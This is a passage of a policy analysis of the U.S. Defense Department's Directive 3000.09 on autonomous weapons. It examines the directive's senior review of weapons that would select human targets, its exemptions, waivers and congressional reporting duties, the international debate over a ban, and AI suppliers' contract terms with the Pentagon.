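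The opposite view is that the sentence had become unnecessary. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when it loses contact has an autonomous mode, so it does not qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption under the 2023 text. If it would choose people, none of the other exemptions could apply, so it would need senior review. The condition about modes also covers weapons on crewed platforms, which the old rule did not. The duty to break off or get more input still applies, and a drone without a link may only be able to break off. Horowitz gave this view some support before the revision, when he said in an interview that CSIS quotes that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound. That does not suggest a plan to let drones choose new targets when jammed.

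This second view is more convincing for a fallback that someone deliberately builds and plans to use than for behavior that nobody intends. Suppose an operator selects a fighter, the drone loses its link, and he disappears under some trees. Another man comes out the other side, and the tracking software follows him instead. Under the 2012 rule, a reviewer could have argued that the design was defective because it let the drone attack someone the operator had not selected. Under the 2023 text, the program office can answer that the drone has no autonomous mode, because its purpose is to attack only the first man. The drone would stay exempt, and the mistake would be a failure that designers must make acceptably rare.

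The word "intended" also allows the dispute about unused modes to arise when a drone's software can search for new people to attack after its link fails, but crews must disable that function under their procedures. The old rule required the design itself to prevent such attacks, which made it harder to rely on procedures alone.

Restoring the sentence would therefore be worthwhile. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in June, would do so. Drones could still finish attacks on targets their operators had selected, and testers would again have a clear standard for what a drone may do when its operator can no longer reach it.

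## The senior review of weapons that would select people

Suppose the Army wants a small loitering munition that an infantry platoon could launch over an area. Its software would search for people carrying weapons and attack them without an operator's approval. No exemption covers this munition, because it would select people by itself. Under the 2023 text, it would need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding.

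### How a weapon reaches the reviewers

The directive's flow chart starts when someone proposes a weapon for formal development or fielding. If the answer to any of the first four questions is yes, the weapon doesn't need the senior review and goes to the ordinary buying process. One question is whether an earlier senior approval already covers the weapon, or whether the military intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous system. The other three match the remaining exemptions, which apply only to materiel targets. The infantry munition needs the review because the answer to all four questions is no.

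The Army then sends a request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, marked for the attention of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which Horowitz directed during the 2023 revision. That under secretary, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second-highest-ranking officer, must all approve the munition before formal development. Before fielding, the policy under secretary, the vice chairman and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees buying and maintenance, must all approve it. The flow chart's fifth and last question is whether the review ended in approval. If the answer is no, the instruction is "Do not develop or field the system."

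The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group helps the reviewers at both stages. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the department's general counsel, its chief AI officer, its director of operational testing and several offices under the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Every member must be a federal employee or an active-duty service member, so outside experts cannot be members.

The first review comes fairly late, when a program is about to enter formal development. In a major program, that stage begins at "Milestone B," the decision to start engineering a product that the military expects to buy. In smaller programs, it begins after a preliminary design review. By then, engineers may have worked on the munition for years and may already have a prototype that can pick out people.

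A weapon that the Pentagon buys ready-made may also skip the first review. The Pentagon requires both reviews for a weapon it will develop and then field. If a company had developed the infantry munition with its own money and offered the Army the finished product, the most natural reading is that only the review before fielding would apply. This matters because the two reviews do not cover the same things.

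### What the reviewers must verify

The 2023 text lists seven checks for each stage.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it in planning and use | Equipment, training and procedures have demonstrated that they allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon keeps to the intended limits, breaks off or gets more input | No separate check |
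| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use account for them | No separate check |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimizes them | Protections are in place, and someone monitors for new causes of failure |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can correct the software quickly |
| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate, and the controls are easy to understand |
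| AI | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethics principles | Use of the AI will follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a legal review |

The 2012 text had eleven checks. The 2023 version added one on AI at each stage and the one on risks to non-targets.

None of the fourteen checks mentions human targets, surrender or wounds. The reviewers would use the same list for the infantry munition as for a drone that attacks radars, although a radar cannot surrender and a farmer is much less likely to be mistaken for a radar than for a soldier.

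The requirement that the design account for "risks to non-targets" comes closest to the problem. A farmer in the search area is clearly a non-target. An enemy soldier who drops his rifle to surrender is a harder case, because he was a target a moment earlier and the directive does not define "non-target." Reviewers could reasonably treat him as a non-target once he surrenders and ask how the software would notice. But they assess the design against "commander and operator intent," so a developer might answer that the commander intended to attack every armed soldier in the area. That answer would be poor, because a commander may not lawfully intend to kill people who have surrendered. However, the legal review, rather than this check, would expose that flaw.

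The check on non-targets also appears only in the first review. A ready-made munition that went straight to the second review would not have to pass that check as a separate requirement, although the testers and lawyers might raise the same concerns.

The legal review is broader, since lawyers must consider whether the weapon is consistent with all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war, including its protection of people who are hors de combat. But lawyers review a weapon before anyone knows the circumstances of a particular attack. They usually ask whether it is unlawful by nature and whether it has any lawful use. They might conclude that the infantry munition is lawful against soldiers in a trench line with no civilians but unlawful in a town, and approve it with limits on where units may use it. How well those limits worked would then depend on the commanders.

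Two of the AI principles matter more for human targets than for objects. The department promises to "minimize unintended bias," which would cover software that mistakes men in one style of clothing for fighters more often than men in another. It also promises to be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior." It could hardly keep that promise for a munition operating beyond radio contact unless the munition could detect its own mistakes.

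Realistic testing would be difficult too. Testers can fire live missiles at old tanks but not at people who are surrendering, so they would have to use dummies, simulations, or volunteers and an unarmed drone, none of which shows well how frightened people behave under attack. The directive sets no numerical standard for the "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements, and adds that reaching them does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. It also makes the research chief responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy, but it does not state those thresholds or require a stricter one for weapons that select people.

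Still, Allen wrote in the CSIS commentary that each certification under the 2012 version required considerable evidence and that getting the signatures was "no easy task." The directive does not oblige the officials to approve a weapon that passes every check, so they could reject the infantry munition simply because they thought a machine should not choose which people to kill. They could also approve the munition without discussing that question. It would be better to add it to the list of checks, along with a question about how the weapon responds to surrender.

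### Who decides that a weapon is exempt

The senior review happens only if someone decides that a weapon needs it, and the directive does not specify who decides. It makes the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for submitting weapons that require approval, which suggests that the organization developing a weapon also decides whether it is exempt. In practice the decision probably starts with the program office. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only when one of these organizations asks.

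The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that the department's buying rules require a written record of each exemption, whichever acquisition process a program uses. But nobody outside the program has to approve the record, and the directive does not specify how much reasoning the record must contain.

This hardly matters for the infantry munition, because no honest official could describe it as exempt. It matters more for a drone with an autonomous mode that the Army plans never to use, or a gun that selects drones by itself but needs an operator to select people. When it is unclear whether a weapon is exempt, a program manager can avoid two reviews by deciding that it is, and an inspector can check the record later. A rule that sent every doubtful case involving human targets to the working group would add little work.

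### When an approved weapon changes

A modified version of an approved weapon needs new approval at both stages if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, "intended target sets" or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved weapon, "so as to fall outside the scope" of the approval. The 2012 text had no equivalent list.

Suppose the reviewers have approved a drone that finds and attacks armored vehicles by itself, and the contractor later offers a software update that lets it recognize people. If the Army wants it to attack those people, the drone must go through both reviews again, even if the hardware is identical, because changing the target set from vehicles to people is clearly a substantial change.

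The scope of the original approval could complicate this. An approval to attack "enemy armored vehicles" plainly excludes attacks on people, but if officials approved a weapon against "enemy ground forces," the Army could argue that soldiers were always included. A new review would still be safer, because the earlier reviewers would have examined software that could not recognize people. To avoid this dispute, officials should write down exactly what a weapon may attack when they approve it.

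The Army might instead want the update to make the drone break off an attack when it detects someone near a tank. The intended targets would still be vehicles. Although the algorithms would change, an update that only makes the drone call off attacks probably stays within the approval. It would still need testing, since the directive requires tests of changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing. The testers should also find out how hard it would be to make the new function target people, because software that can find people to avoid them can usually find them for an attack as well. If a later update or a setting available to the operator let the drone target people, it would need a new review before anyone used it that way.

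Software that learns from examples creates a less obvious problem. Suppose engineers retrain the drone on new video because the enemy has started using pickup trucks and motorcycles. The target set is still described as "military vehicles," but the drone now attacks motorcycles, which barely hide their riders, and it might dive at a man pushing a bicycle. Each round of training has moved the weapon closer to targeting people, although nobody decided that it should.

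Sending every retrained model back to the senior officials would not work either. Before the 2023 revision, Allen warned that this could make a formidable process insurmountable. He proposed that reviewers approve a developer's methods for producing training data and testing updates, and state in advance which new features would require another review. The 2023 text comes close to this with its test of whether a change falls outside the approved scope, but it does not require the approval to list such features. It also does not specify who judges whether a change is substantial. The ability to recognize people would be an obvious feature to list for any weapon approved only against objects.

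### Experiments, exercises and commanders

A weapon needs the second approval only before "fielding," which means making it available for operational use or putting it into such use. The definition excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The Army could therefore let a prototype of the infantry munition select and attack dummies on a desert range without the second approval. If formal development had not begun, the Army would not need the first approval either.

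This is sensible because officials cannot judge a weapon that nobody has tried. The risk is that an experiment gradually becomes a deployment. To limit that risk, the definition covers prototypes and quick purchases as well as major programs, so calling a weapon a prototype does not exempt it from review once troops have it for combat. A "combat evaluation" against real enemies would almost certainly count as operational use.

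Combatant commanders, who run American military operations around the world, must ensure that no one uses or modifies an exempt weapon outside its exemption without senior approval. Suppose a base's exempt anti-drone gun could also select people on its own, and intelligence warns of a ground assault that night. The base commander would have to have an operator select the attackers, if the gun's design and approval allowed this, or ask Washington for a waiver.

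A commander who broke this rule would be disobeying department policy, but the directive sets no penalties of its own. It also doesn't require a technical lock, which would be more reliable than a rule when attackers have already reached the fence.

### Waivers

Both texts let the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive requirements of the review when the military urgently needs a weapon. Neither bars waivers for weapons that select people, sets a time limit or defines urgency. Human Rights Watch counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes.

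The 2012 version was somewhat stricter about waivers. It allowed the two under secretaries "and" the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to request one, which may have meant that they had to ask together. The 2023 text has "or," so any one of the four reviewing officials can ask. The 2012 version required an "urgent military operational need," and the 2023 text drops "operational." The 2012 waiver also covered the review's requirements "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review." The 2023 text omits that exception, so the Deputy Secretary can waive everything in the section on senior review, including both legal checks.

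Even under a waiver, a weapon still needs legal review before it goes to war. A different part of the 2023 text requires the services to ensure that lawyers review the purchase or modification of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. That part also refers to the department's separate directive on its law of war program. Section 4.2 does not let the Deputy Secretary waive this legal review or that directive.

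The change still weakens the process. The 2012 text required a finished legal review, in coordination with the department's general counsel, before a weapon with a waiver reached the troops. Under the 2023 text, the services must still conduct a review, but a waiver can remove the step at which senior officials confirm that lawyers have finished it. A service in a hurry would then rely mostly on its own lawyers and schedule. The drafters should have kept the old exception, since it was only ten words long and prevented any argument, though they may have thought the other provisions made it redundant.

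The other general duties also apply after a waiver, because they appear elsewhere in the directive. The infantry munition would still have to undergo realistic testing, allow appropriate human judgment and keep to its intended time and area. But three people outside the Army would no longer have to check these things before it could be used against people.

There is a reasonable case for a waiver. If an enemy introduced a weapon that overwhelmed American outposts, people could die during the months spent waiting for approvals. But that case supports a temporary waiver that lapses unless the reviewers later approve the weapon, and the directive does not require such a limit.

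### What the public knows about the record

The Pentagon has not published how many weapons officials have reviewed, approved, rejected or exempted through waivers. As of 2019, no weapon had needed the review, according to a Pentagon spokesperson quoted by Breaking Defense. The outlet wrote that perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon with the combination of features that requires review, or perhaps officials had waived the review for any such weapon.

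The first explanation is more likely. Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, wrote in 2022 that no organization in the department had "even tried" to get a weapon through the review, which he took as evidence of how demanding the process was. That would be an odd claim if programs had been asking for waivers. Programs probably had other reasons not to try, too. The exemptions already covered most of what the services wanted, including missiles that search for a selected ship, and some developers wrongly believed that the policy banned autonomous weapons.

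Much less information is public about the period since the 2023 revision. Officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop that year whether they had approved any autonomous weapon. In November 2023 a spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, as Bajak reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (2023). Replicator was a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026. Deputy Secretary Hicks, who sponsored the plan, had approved the revised directive and could waive the review. There is no public evidence that Hicks waived it.

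Officials were still saying little about specific weapons in December 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had already developed lethal autonomous weapons.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever considered a weapon meant to select people. The statements from 2019 and 2022 suggest that they had not by then. Officials' silence since 2022 is consistent with anything from no applications to several secret approvals. Secrecy about a weapon's sensors and tactics is easy to defend, because an enemy could use the details. It is harder to see what an enemy would gain from learning how many weapons had gone through the review, or whether any selected people.

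### What Congress must be told

Congress has tried to find out more by adding a requirement to the annual defense act in each of three successive years. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), Congress was building on earlier requirements as the issue became more prominent.

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and to describe and explain the change. If the department has finished the update that President Trump ordered in June 2026, the committees should learn of it within a month, even if the public does not.

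The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through the end of 2029. According to *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the report must list weapons approved, exempted by waiver, rejected or still under review, with the relevant dates. The first report was due by December 31, 2025, and the second is due at the end of this month. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the first one. The law permits a classified annex, so even a published version might omit the most interesting entries.

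Under the act for fiscal 2026, the department must notify the committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long the department expects it to last. The main notice must be unclassified, but it too may have a classified annex. The duty also covers "any successor directive," so it would still apply if the Pentagon reissued the policy under another number. The same section added legal reviews to the annual report, which should partly make up for the words removed from the waiver clause in 2023.

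The department's duties to report waivers to Congress have gaps. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department does not have to tell Congress when it extends a waiver beyond the expected period, or give regular updates on a waiver with no end date. Congress also may not learn of a waiver until 30 days after the Deputy Secretary grants it, by which time troops might already have used the weapon.

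The larger gap is that the annual list seems to omit weapons that their developers declared exempt from the senior review. It covers weapons that went through the review, are going through it or received a waiver from it, so Congress would not see the exemption decisions, which most need checking. The list's categories also do not separate weapons that select people from those that select objects. Committee members can ask, and a good description of a weapon would usually make this clear, but the law could require the department to state whether each weapon would select people.

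### New orders and new offices

Two changes in 2025 affected offices involved in the review without altering the directive. In May, Hegseth cut the staff of the operational testing office by about half, leaving fewer people to check test results. The office's director has a representative in the working group, sets standards for realistic tests and evaluates whether weapons under the office's oversight have met them. In August, the department made its chief AI officer report to the research under secretary, whom the AI office advises and who is one of the three officials who approve a weapon before formal development.

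The department's leaders have also pushed for speed. In July 2025, Hegseth issued an order giving commanders at the level of colonel more freedom to buy and test small drones. In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, he declared that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The memorandum did not abolish the senior review, but an official who took it seriously would find it harder to delay a weapon for more tests. As more units buy their own drones, more people also have to know when a weapon needs approval.

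President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 could support either a looser or a stricter review. In it, the White House told national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable, which it defines as including the ability to monitor and correct a system. It ordered the update of Directive 3000.09 without mentioning senior review, waivers or human targets. Hegseth could therefore keep the review process, shorten it or drop parts of it and still argue that he had followed the order. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the memorandum as speeding up adoption and revoking some Biden administration restrictions.

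Other changes affect who buys autonomous weapons. By early July 2026 Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, as Williams reported in *Under new management* (2026). On September 30 he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone operations, according to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

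The command does not exist yet, and creating it requires action by Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memorandum that calls for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The command's planners are to consult Congress by the end of this year about giving it powers that normally belong to the services, including the power to buy equipment. According to the memorandum, the Secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

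If a new command both bought and used autonomous weapons, the 2023 text would not make its commander responsible for submitting them for senior review. That duty falls on the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies. Other combatant commands must only keep their use of weapons within the approved limits. The general requirement for senior approval would still bind the new command, because the directive applies to the whole department. But the missing duty could matter, because this command might be more likely than any other to want a weapon that selects people. The pending update could assign the duty by adding the command to the list.

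## Whether autonomous attack on people should be forbidden

Under the directive, senior officials may approve a weapon that selects human targets by itself. Human Rights Watch, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many governments want a treaty that would forbid such weapons. The US government wants to keep judging them one at a time under the existing law of war.

### What the critics would ban

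Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in November 2012, two days before the Pentagon issued the directive. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, written with the clinic and published in April 2013, described the directive as "in effect a moratorium" on these weapons, with the possibility of waivers. This overstated the restriction, because what the review called a waiver was mostly the ordinary senior approval for weapons outside the exemptions. The two groups' 2023 review more accurately states that the directive does not absolutely prohibit any autonomous weapon.

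By 2023 Human Rights Watch and the clinic had also made their demands more specific. They wanted one ban on weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control" and another on autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal under rules that kept humans in control of them.

The ICRC, which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, takes a similar position. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict, and those designed or used to target humans directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature," such as tanks, warships and radars, which are military in themselves rather than because of their location or use. These weapons would also need human supervision and limits on how long and over what area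 they operate, and could be used only where there are no civilians.

ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language for the ban. The ban would cover any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons," or whose target profile represents a person. (A target profile is the general description, such as a shape or heat pattern, that a weapon compares with its sensor readings.) The quoted phrase closely follows the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would forbid the weapons that require senior review under the directive because they select people. It would not affect a missile aimed at a fighter whom an operator had selected, or a Phalanx firing at missiles.

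### Surrender and wounds

The ICRC's legal argument starts from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot know exactly whom it will strike, or when. The law requires people, not machines, to judge whether an attack is lawful, so before activating the weapon, the user has to judge every strike it might make. That is realistic only if the targets' legal status will probably stay the same until the strike. This is usually true of warships, but a soldier's legal status can change within seconds.

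The weapon's sensors are unlikely to make up for this. There is no single agreed way to surrender, and even a white flag is ambiguous. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat it as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may look much like one about to shoulder a weapon. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently from pain or move toward the enemy to get medical care. The ICRC adds that releasing swarms of weapons that cannot recognize surrendering or wounded soldiers might amount to a denial of quarter, which is fighting so that nobody survives and is forbidden by law.

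One objection is that an artillery shell cannot recognize surrender either, yet armies may lawfully shell an enemy trench. The comparison holds only partly, because someone has usually decided that there are fighters in that trench, and an observer who sees them surrender can stop the shelling. A munition that searches for people may find them long after anyone last checked the area.

The argument also depends partly on technology. Software may become good at spotting raised hands in clear video, but judging what an injured or frightened person intends is harder. There is little public evidence of how well any weapon does either, so for now the argument is a good reason not to field such weapons but a weaker reason to ban them permanently.

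### Killing by sensor

The argument from dignity would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. In a 2023 appeal quoted in *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross." An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) objected that these weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations." On this view, whoever kills a person should at least recognize the target as a person, which a machine matching heat patterns cannot do.

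In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States argued that if a new technology advances values such as the protection of civilians, using it is likely to be more ethical than refraining. This argument is based on a weapon's results, but better accuracy would not answer the dignity argument, which concerns how a person dies.

Ordinary warfare is a problem for the dignity argument because a gunner firing at a map coordinate does not recognize the victims as people either. Supporters of the argument can reply that the gunner has still decided to attack the people at that spot, while the user of an autonomous weapon leaves the choice of victim to a sensor. This difference is real, but reasonable people disagree about how much it matters, and testing the weapon could not settle that disagreement.

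### Who answers for a death

If an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered, prosecutors may have no one to charge. The commander did not choose the victims and may not have foreseen the attack, the programmers finished their work years earlier, and a machine cannot stand trial. Human Rights Watch lists accountability among its serious concerns about the weapons the 2023 directive allows.

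The United States replies in its submission that a state remains responsible for everything its armed forces do, and that individuals remain responsible for their own violations. It adds that automatic logs could make investigations easier. Draft articles it proposed with six allies in 2023 would also forbid weapons designed to carry out attacks for which their commanders and operators would not be responsible.

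These rules would make it clear who is formally responsible, but a criminal court usually needs proof of what someone knew or intended. Logs of what a weapon did may not prove that anybody was at fault. The same is true of less autonomous weapons. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew that killed two British airmen in 2003 had not been negligent. Still, when the Gettysburg fired at American jets in 2024, investigators could examine the captain's decision and call it unreasonable. With an autonomous weapon, they might be able to examine only the much earlier decision to release it.

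### A policy that officials can change

In 2013 Human Rights Watch and the clinic worried that the directive would not last. The original text was due to expire in November 2022 unless the Pentagon renewed it, and the groups expected pressure to abandon it if other countries fielded autonomous weapons. The directive also bound only the Defense Department, not the CIA, which was carrying out its own drone strikes.

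The policy has lasted longer than they feared. The Pentagon renewed it in 2017 and kept the senior review when it reissued the policy in 2023. But in June 2026 President Trump ordered it updated within 90 days, so it could change quickly.

A treaty would be harder, though not impossible, to abandon. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention because of the threat from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could face the same pressure in a crisis, and it would not bind the United States unless the United States joined.

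### The case for judging each weapon

The American submission holds that the law of war already applies to every weapon and does not forbid weapons that select targets. The law imposes duties on people, so the weapon does not have to determine whether someone has surrendered. Its users must instead rely on it in good faith and with due diligence, considering its likely performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. A commander might then lawfully release a munition that seeks out and attacks armed people over an isolated trench line but not over a town, whereas a ban would rule out both uses.

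As evidence, the submission notes that armed forces have used Aegis, Patriot and homing missiles for decades "without legal controversy." This record supports the claim that autonomous target selection can be lawful. But these weapons mostly select aircraft, ships and missiles, so the record doesn't show that autonomously selecting people as targets can be lawful.

The submission also argues that autonomy may reduce mistakes. Software can combine data from several sensors, choose a precise aim point and give commanders more "tactical patience," meaning time to watch a situation develop before ordering a strike. A ban might therefore leave armies using cruder weapons that kill more civilians. This is plausible, but most of these benefits do not require the weapon to choose its own targets. A drone can combine sensor readings and wait for a clearer view while an operator selects the target.

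Autonomous selection has a clearer advantage when jamming cuts off the operator. Horowitz relies on an accountable human to authorize force beforehand, which works better for a ship than for a person, whose status may change afterward. Scharre and Horowitz object that a broad definition would cover old homing torpedoes. This objection is weaker against the ICRC's proposed ban, which depends on the type of target and would leave those torpedoes legal.

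The United States is also right that a human in control does not guarantee human judgment. Its submission says that an operator who approves a machine's recommendations by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment." The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) cites Israel's Lavender program, which recommended people in Gaza as targets. Operators reportedly spent as little as twenty seconds on a target. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have stopped this, because people approved the strikes, and the ICRC's position paper does not cover such software.

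According to the same article, American delegates regularly argue that fixed standards of human control would put American forces at a disadvantage against adversaries who ignore them. Human Rights Watch and the clinic anticipated this problem in 2013 but concluded that every country should be bound, because one country's restraint may not survive competition. Both arguments depend on whether rivals would obey a treaty. Compliance would be difficult to verify, since a software update could turn a drone that hunts tanks into one that hunts people. But giving up weapons that select people would probably be a smaller military loss than giving up automatic missile defenses, because operators usually have more time to select a person than to select a missile.

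Finally, the submission argues that a weapon may be suitable in one place and unsuitable in another, so officials should examine how the military plans to use it. Such a review can also adapt as technology improves. But it protects people only if the reviewers ask the right questions, and the directive's checks do not mention surrender. Because the Pentagon keeps the results secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers ask about it anyway.

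### A principle or a judgment of risk

Neither version of the directive explains why its exemptions for autonomous weapons leave out human targets. If the drafters left them out only because of the risk, good enough test results could one day justify exempting a gun that selects which people to shoot, but not if they did so on principle.

Most of the evidence suggests that the directive's treatment of human targets reflects a judgment of risk. The directive allows officials to approve weapons that select people as targets, subject to the same checks as weapons that attack radars. The draft articles would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to target civilians, but not those designed to target enemy soldiers. The American government's flexible reading of "appropriate" human judgment also supports this interpretation.

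The main evidence that the rule reflects a principle is that even non-lethal autonomous weapons need senior review if they target people. A heat ray that drives intruders back is much less likely to kill anyone than a gun that shoots down drones near a busy airport, yet only the gun can be exempt from that review. This suggests that the drafters thought it mattered in itself that a machine chooses a person as a target, but they may just have been cautious about a use that nobody had tried. A public explanation from them would be better evidence.

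Among the critics, the ICRC also bases its legal argument mostly on risk rather than principle. It finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant danger of violations. An isolated trench line might be one of the few exceptions. The ICRC argues for banning the weapons there too, because weapons built for the battlefield could spread to police forces and armed groups. One could also argue that a simple ban would prevent more unlawful deaths than reviews that sometimes go wrong. Many governments reasoned similarly about mines, concluding that restrictions on use had not protected civilians well enough.

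### People and the vehicles they are in

A ban on autonomous attacks against people could still allow attacks that kill the crews of tanks and aircraft, because the target profile of a tank does not represent a person. The ICRC accepts this, since its examples of permitted targets include armored personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships.

This distinction makes sense under the legal argument, because an enemy tank is likely to remain a lawful target from the weapon's activation until it strikes. It fits the dignity argument poorly, because a weapon that selects a tank by sensor kills the crew as mechanically as one that selects a soldier on foot. Anyone who objects to killing by sensor as such should probably object to both.

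Experience with mines suggests that a distinction between people and vehicles as targets can work. The Ottawa Convention bans mines designed to be set off by a person but allows those designed for vehicles. That rule has lasted since the treaty took effect in 1999, despite disputes about vehicle mines so sensitive that a person can set them off.

Small vehicles would probably cause similar disputes over autonomous weapons, since a weapon that recognizes motorcycles would in effect be shooting at riders. The ICRC's other proposed rule would help by barring autonomous weapons from targeting ordinary motorcycles, which are military objectives only while fighters are using them. The rule would also restrict defenders. A fishing boat packed with explosives is also a military objective because of its use, so a warship's automatic gun could not select it without an operator.

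The two rules work much better together, because a treaty that banned only human target profiles would still allow autonomous attacks on pickup trucks and motorcycles, which both fighters and civilians use.

### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines and ban blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting possible rules, but it works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement.

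According to the Lieber Institute article, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control at a session in March 2026. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. In 2024, the United States had said that the time was not right to negotiate a treaty and that the experts should first clarify how existing law applies and whether it has gaps.

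The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on November 20, 2026 without a decision to start negotiations. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 member states could not agree on a specific mandate for a binding treaty. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), they agreed that the experts should keep working on a text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate.

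Most governments seem to want a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 130 countries in favor in August, while its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports 98 at the midpoint of the conference. The larger figure presumably includes countries that expressed support elsewhere or in earlier years.

But a state can support a treaty without supporting a ban on targeting people. The ICRC pointed out in its August paper that the experts' draft contained no such ban and had dropped an earlier clause limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The ICRC still thought the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and hoped to add both rules. So even if the conference had agreed to negotiate, the talks might have begun from a text that let autonomous weapons target enemy soldiers.

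The delay matters because the ICRC thinks a ban would work best before anyone develops such weapons. The reported drone attack near Bakhmut suggests that some already exist.

### What the directive promises a supplier

A contract dispute in early 2026 made the question of limits more practical. The AI company Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the Pentagon would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use."

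Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense," but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that Anthropic had offered to help the department improve that reliability and that the department had not accepted. Anthropic thus based the limit it wanted on risk rather than on opposition in principle, and the limit covered autonomous attacks on objects as well as people.

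OpenAI instead reached an agreement with the department. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause that lets the department use its system "for all lawful purposes," subject to existing safety and oversight rules. The department may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where a law, a regulation or "Department policy" requires human control. The contract also cites the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 as requiring rigorous verification and testing.

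The clause about human control is weaker than it looks, because the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not a person's control over each attack. The 2023 revision removed several references to "control." Human Rights Watch reports that a Pentagon official told civil society groups the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment." If senior officials approved a weapon that selected people by itself, the clause arguably would not stop OpenAI's model from directing it, unless another law or policy required human control.

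The directive gives a supplier more assurance about testing and legal review. A weapon that selects people should also go through senior review, unless the Deputy Secretary waives it. But the directive does not guarantee that the military will never use the supplier's product to select people, or that the policy will stay the same. The contract cites the 2023 text by date when it mentions testing, which suggests that the testing duty was meant to survive a revision, but the clause on human control refers only to "Department policy", without a date.

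OpenAI also relies on technical limits. It says it is not putting its models on "edge devices," meaning computers on the equipment itself, where an autonomous weapon might use them. That makes it harder to use the models to run a munition that has lost contact with its base, whatever the directive allows.

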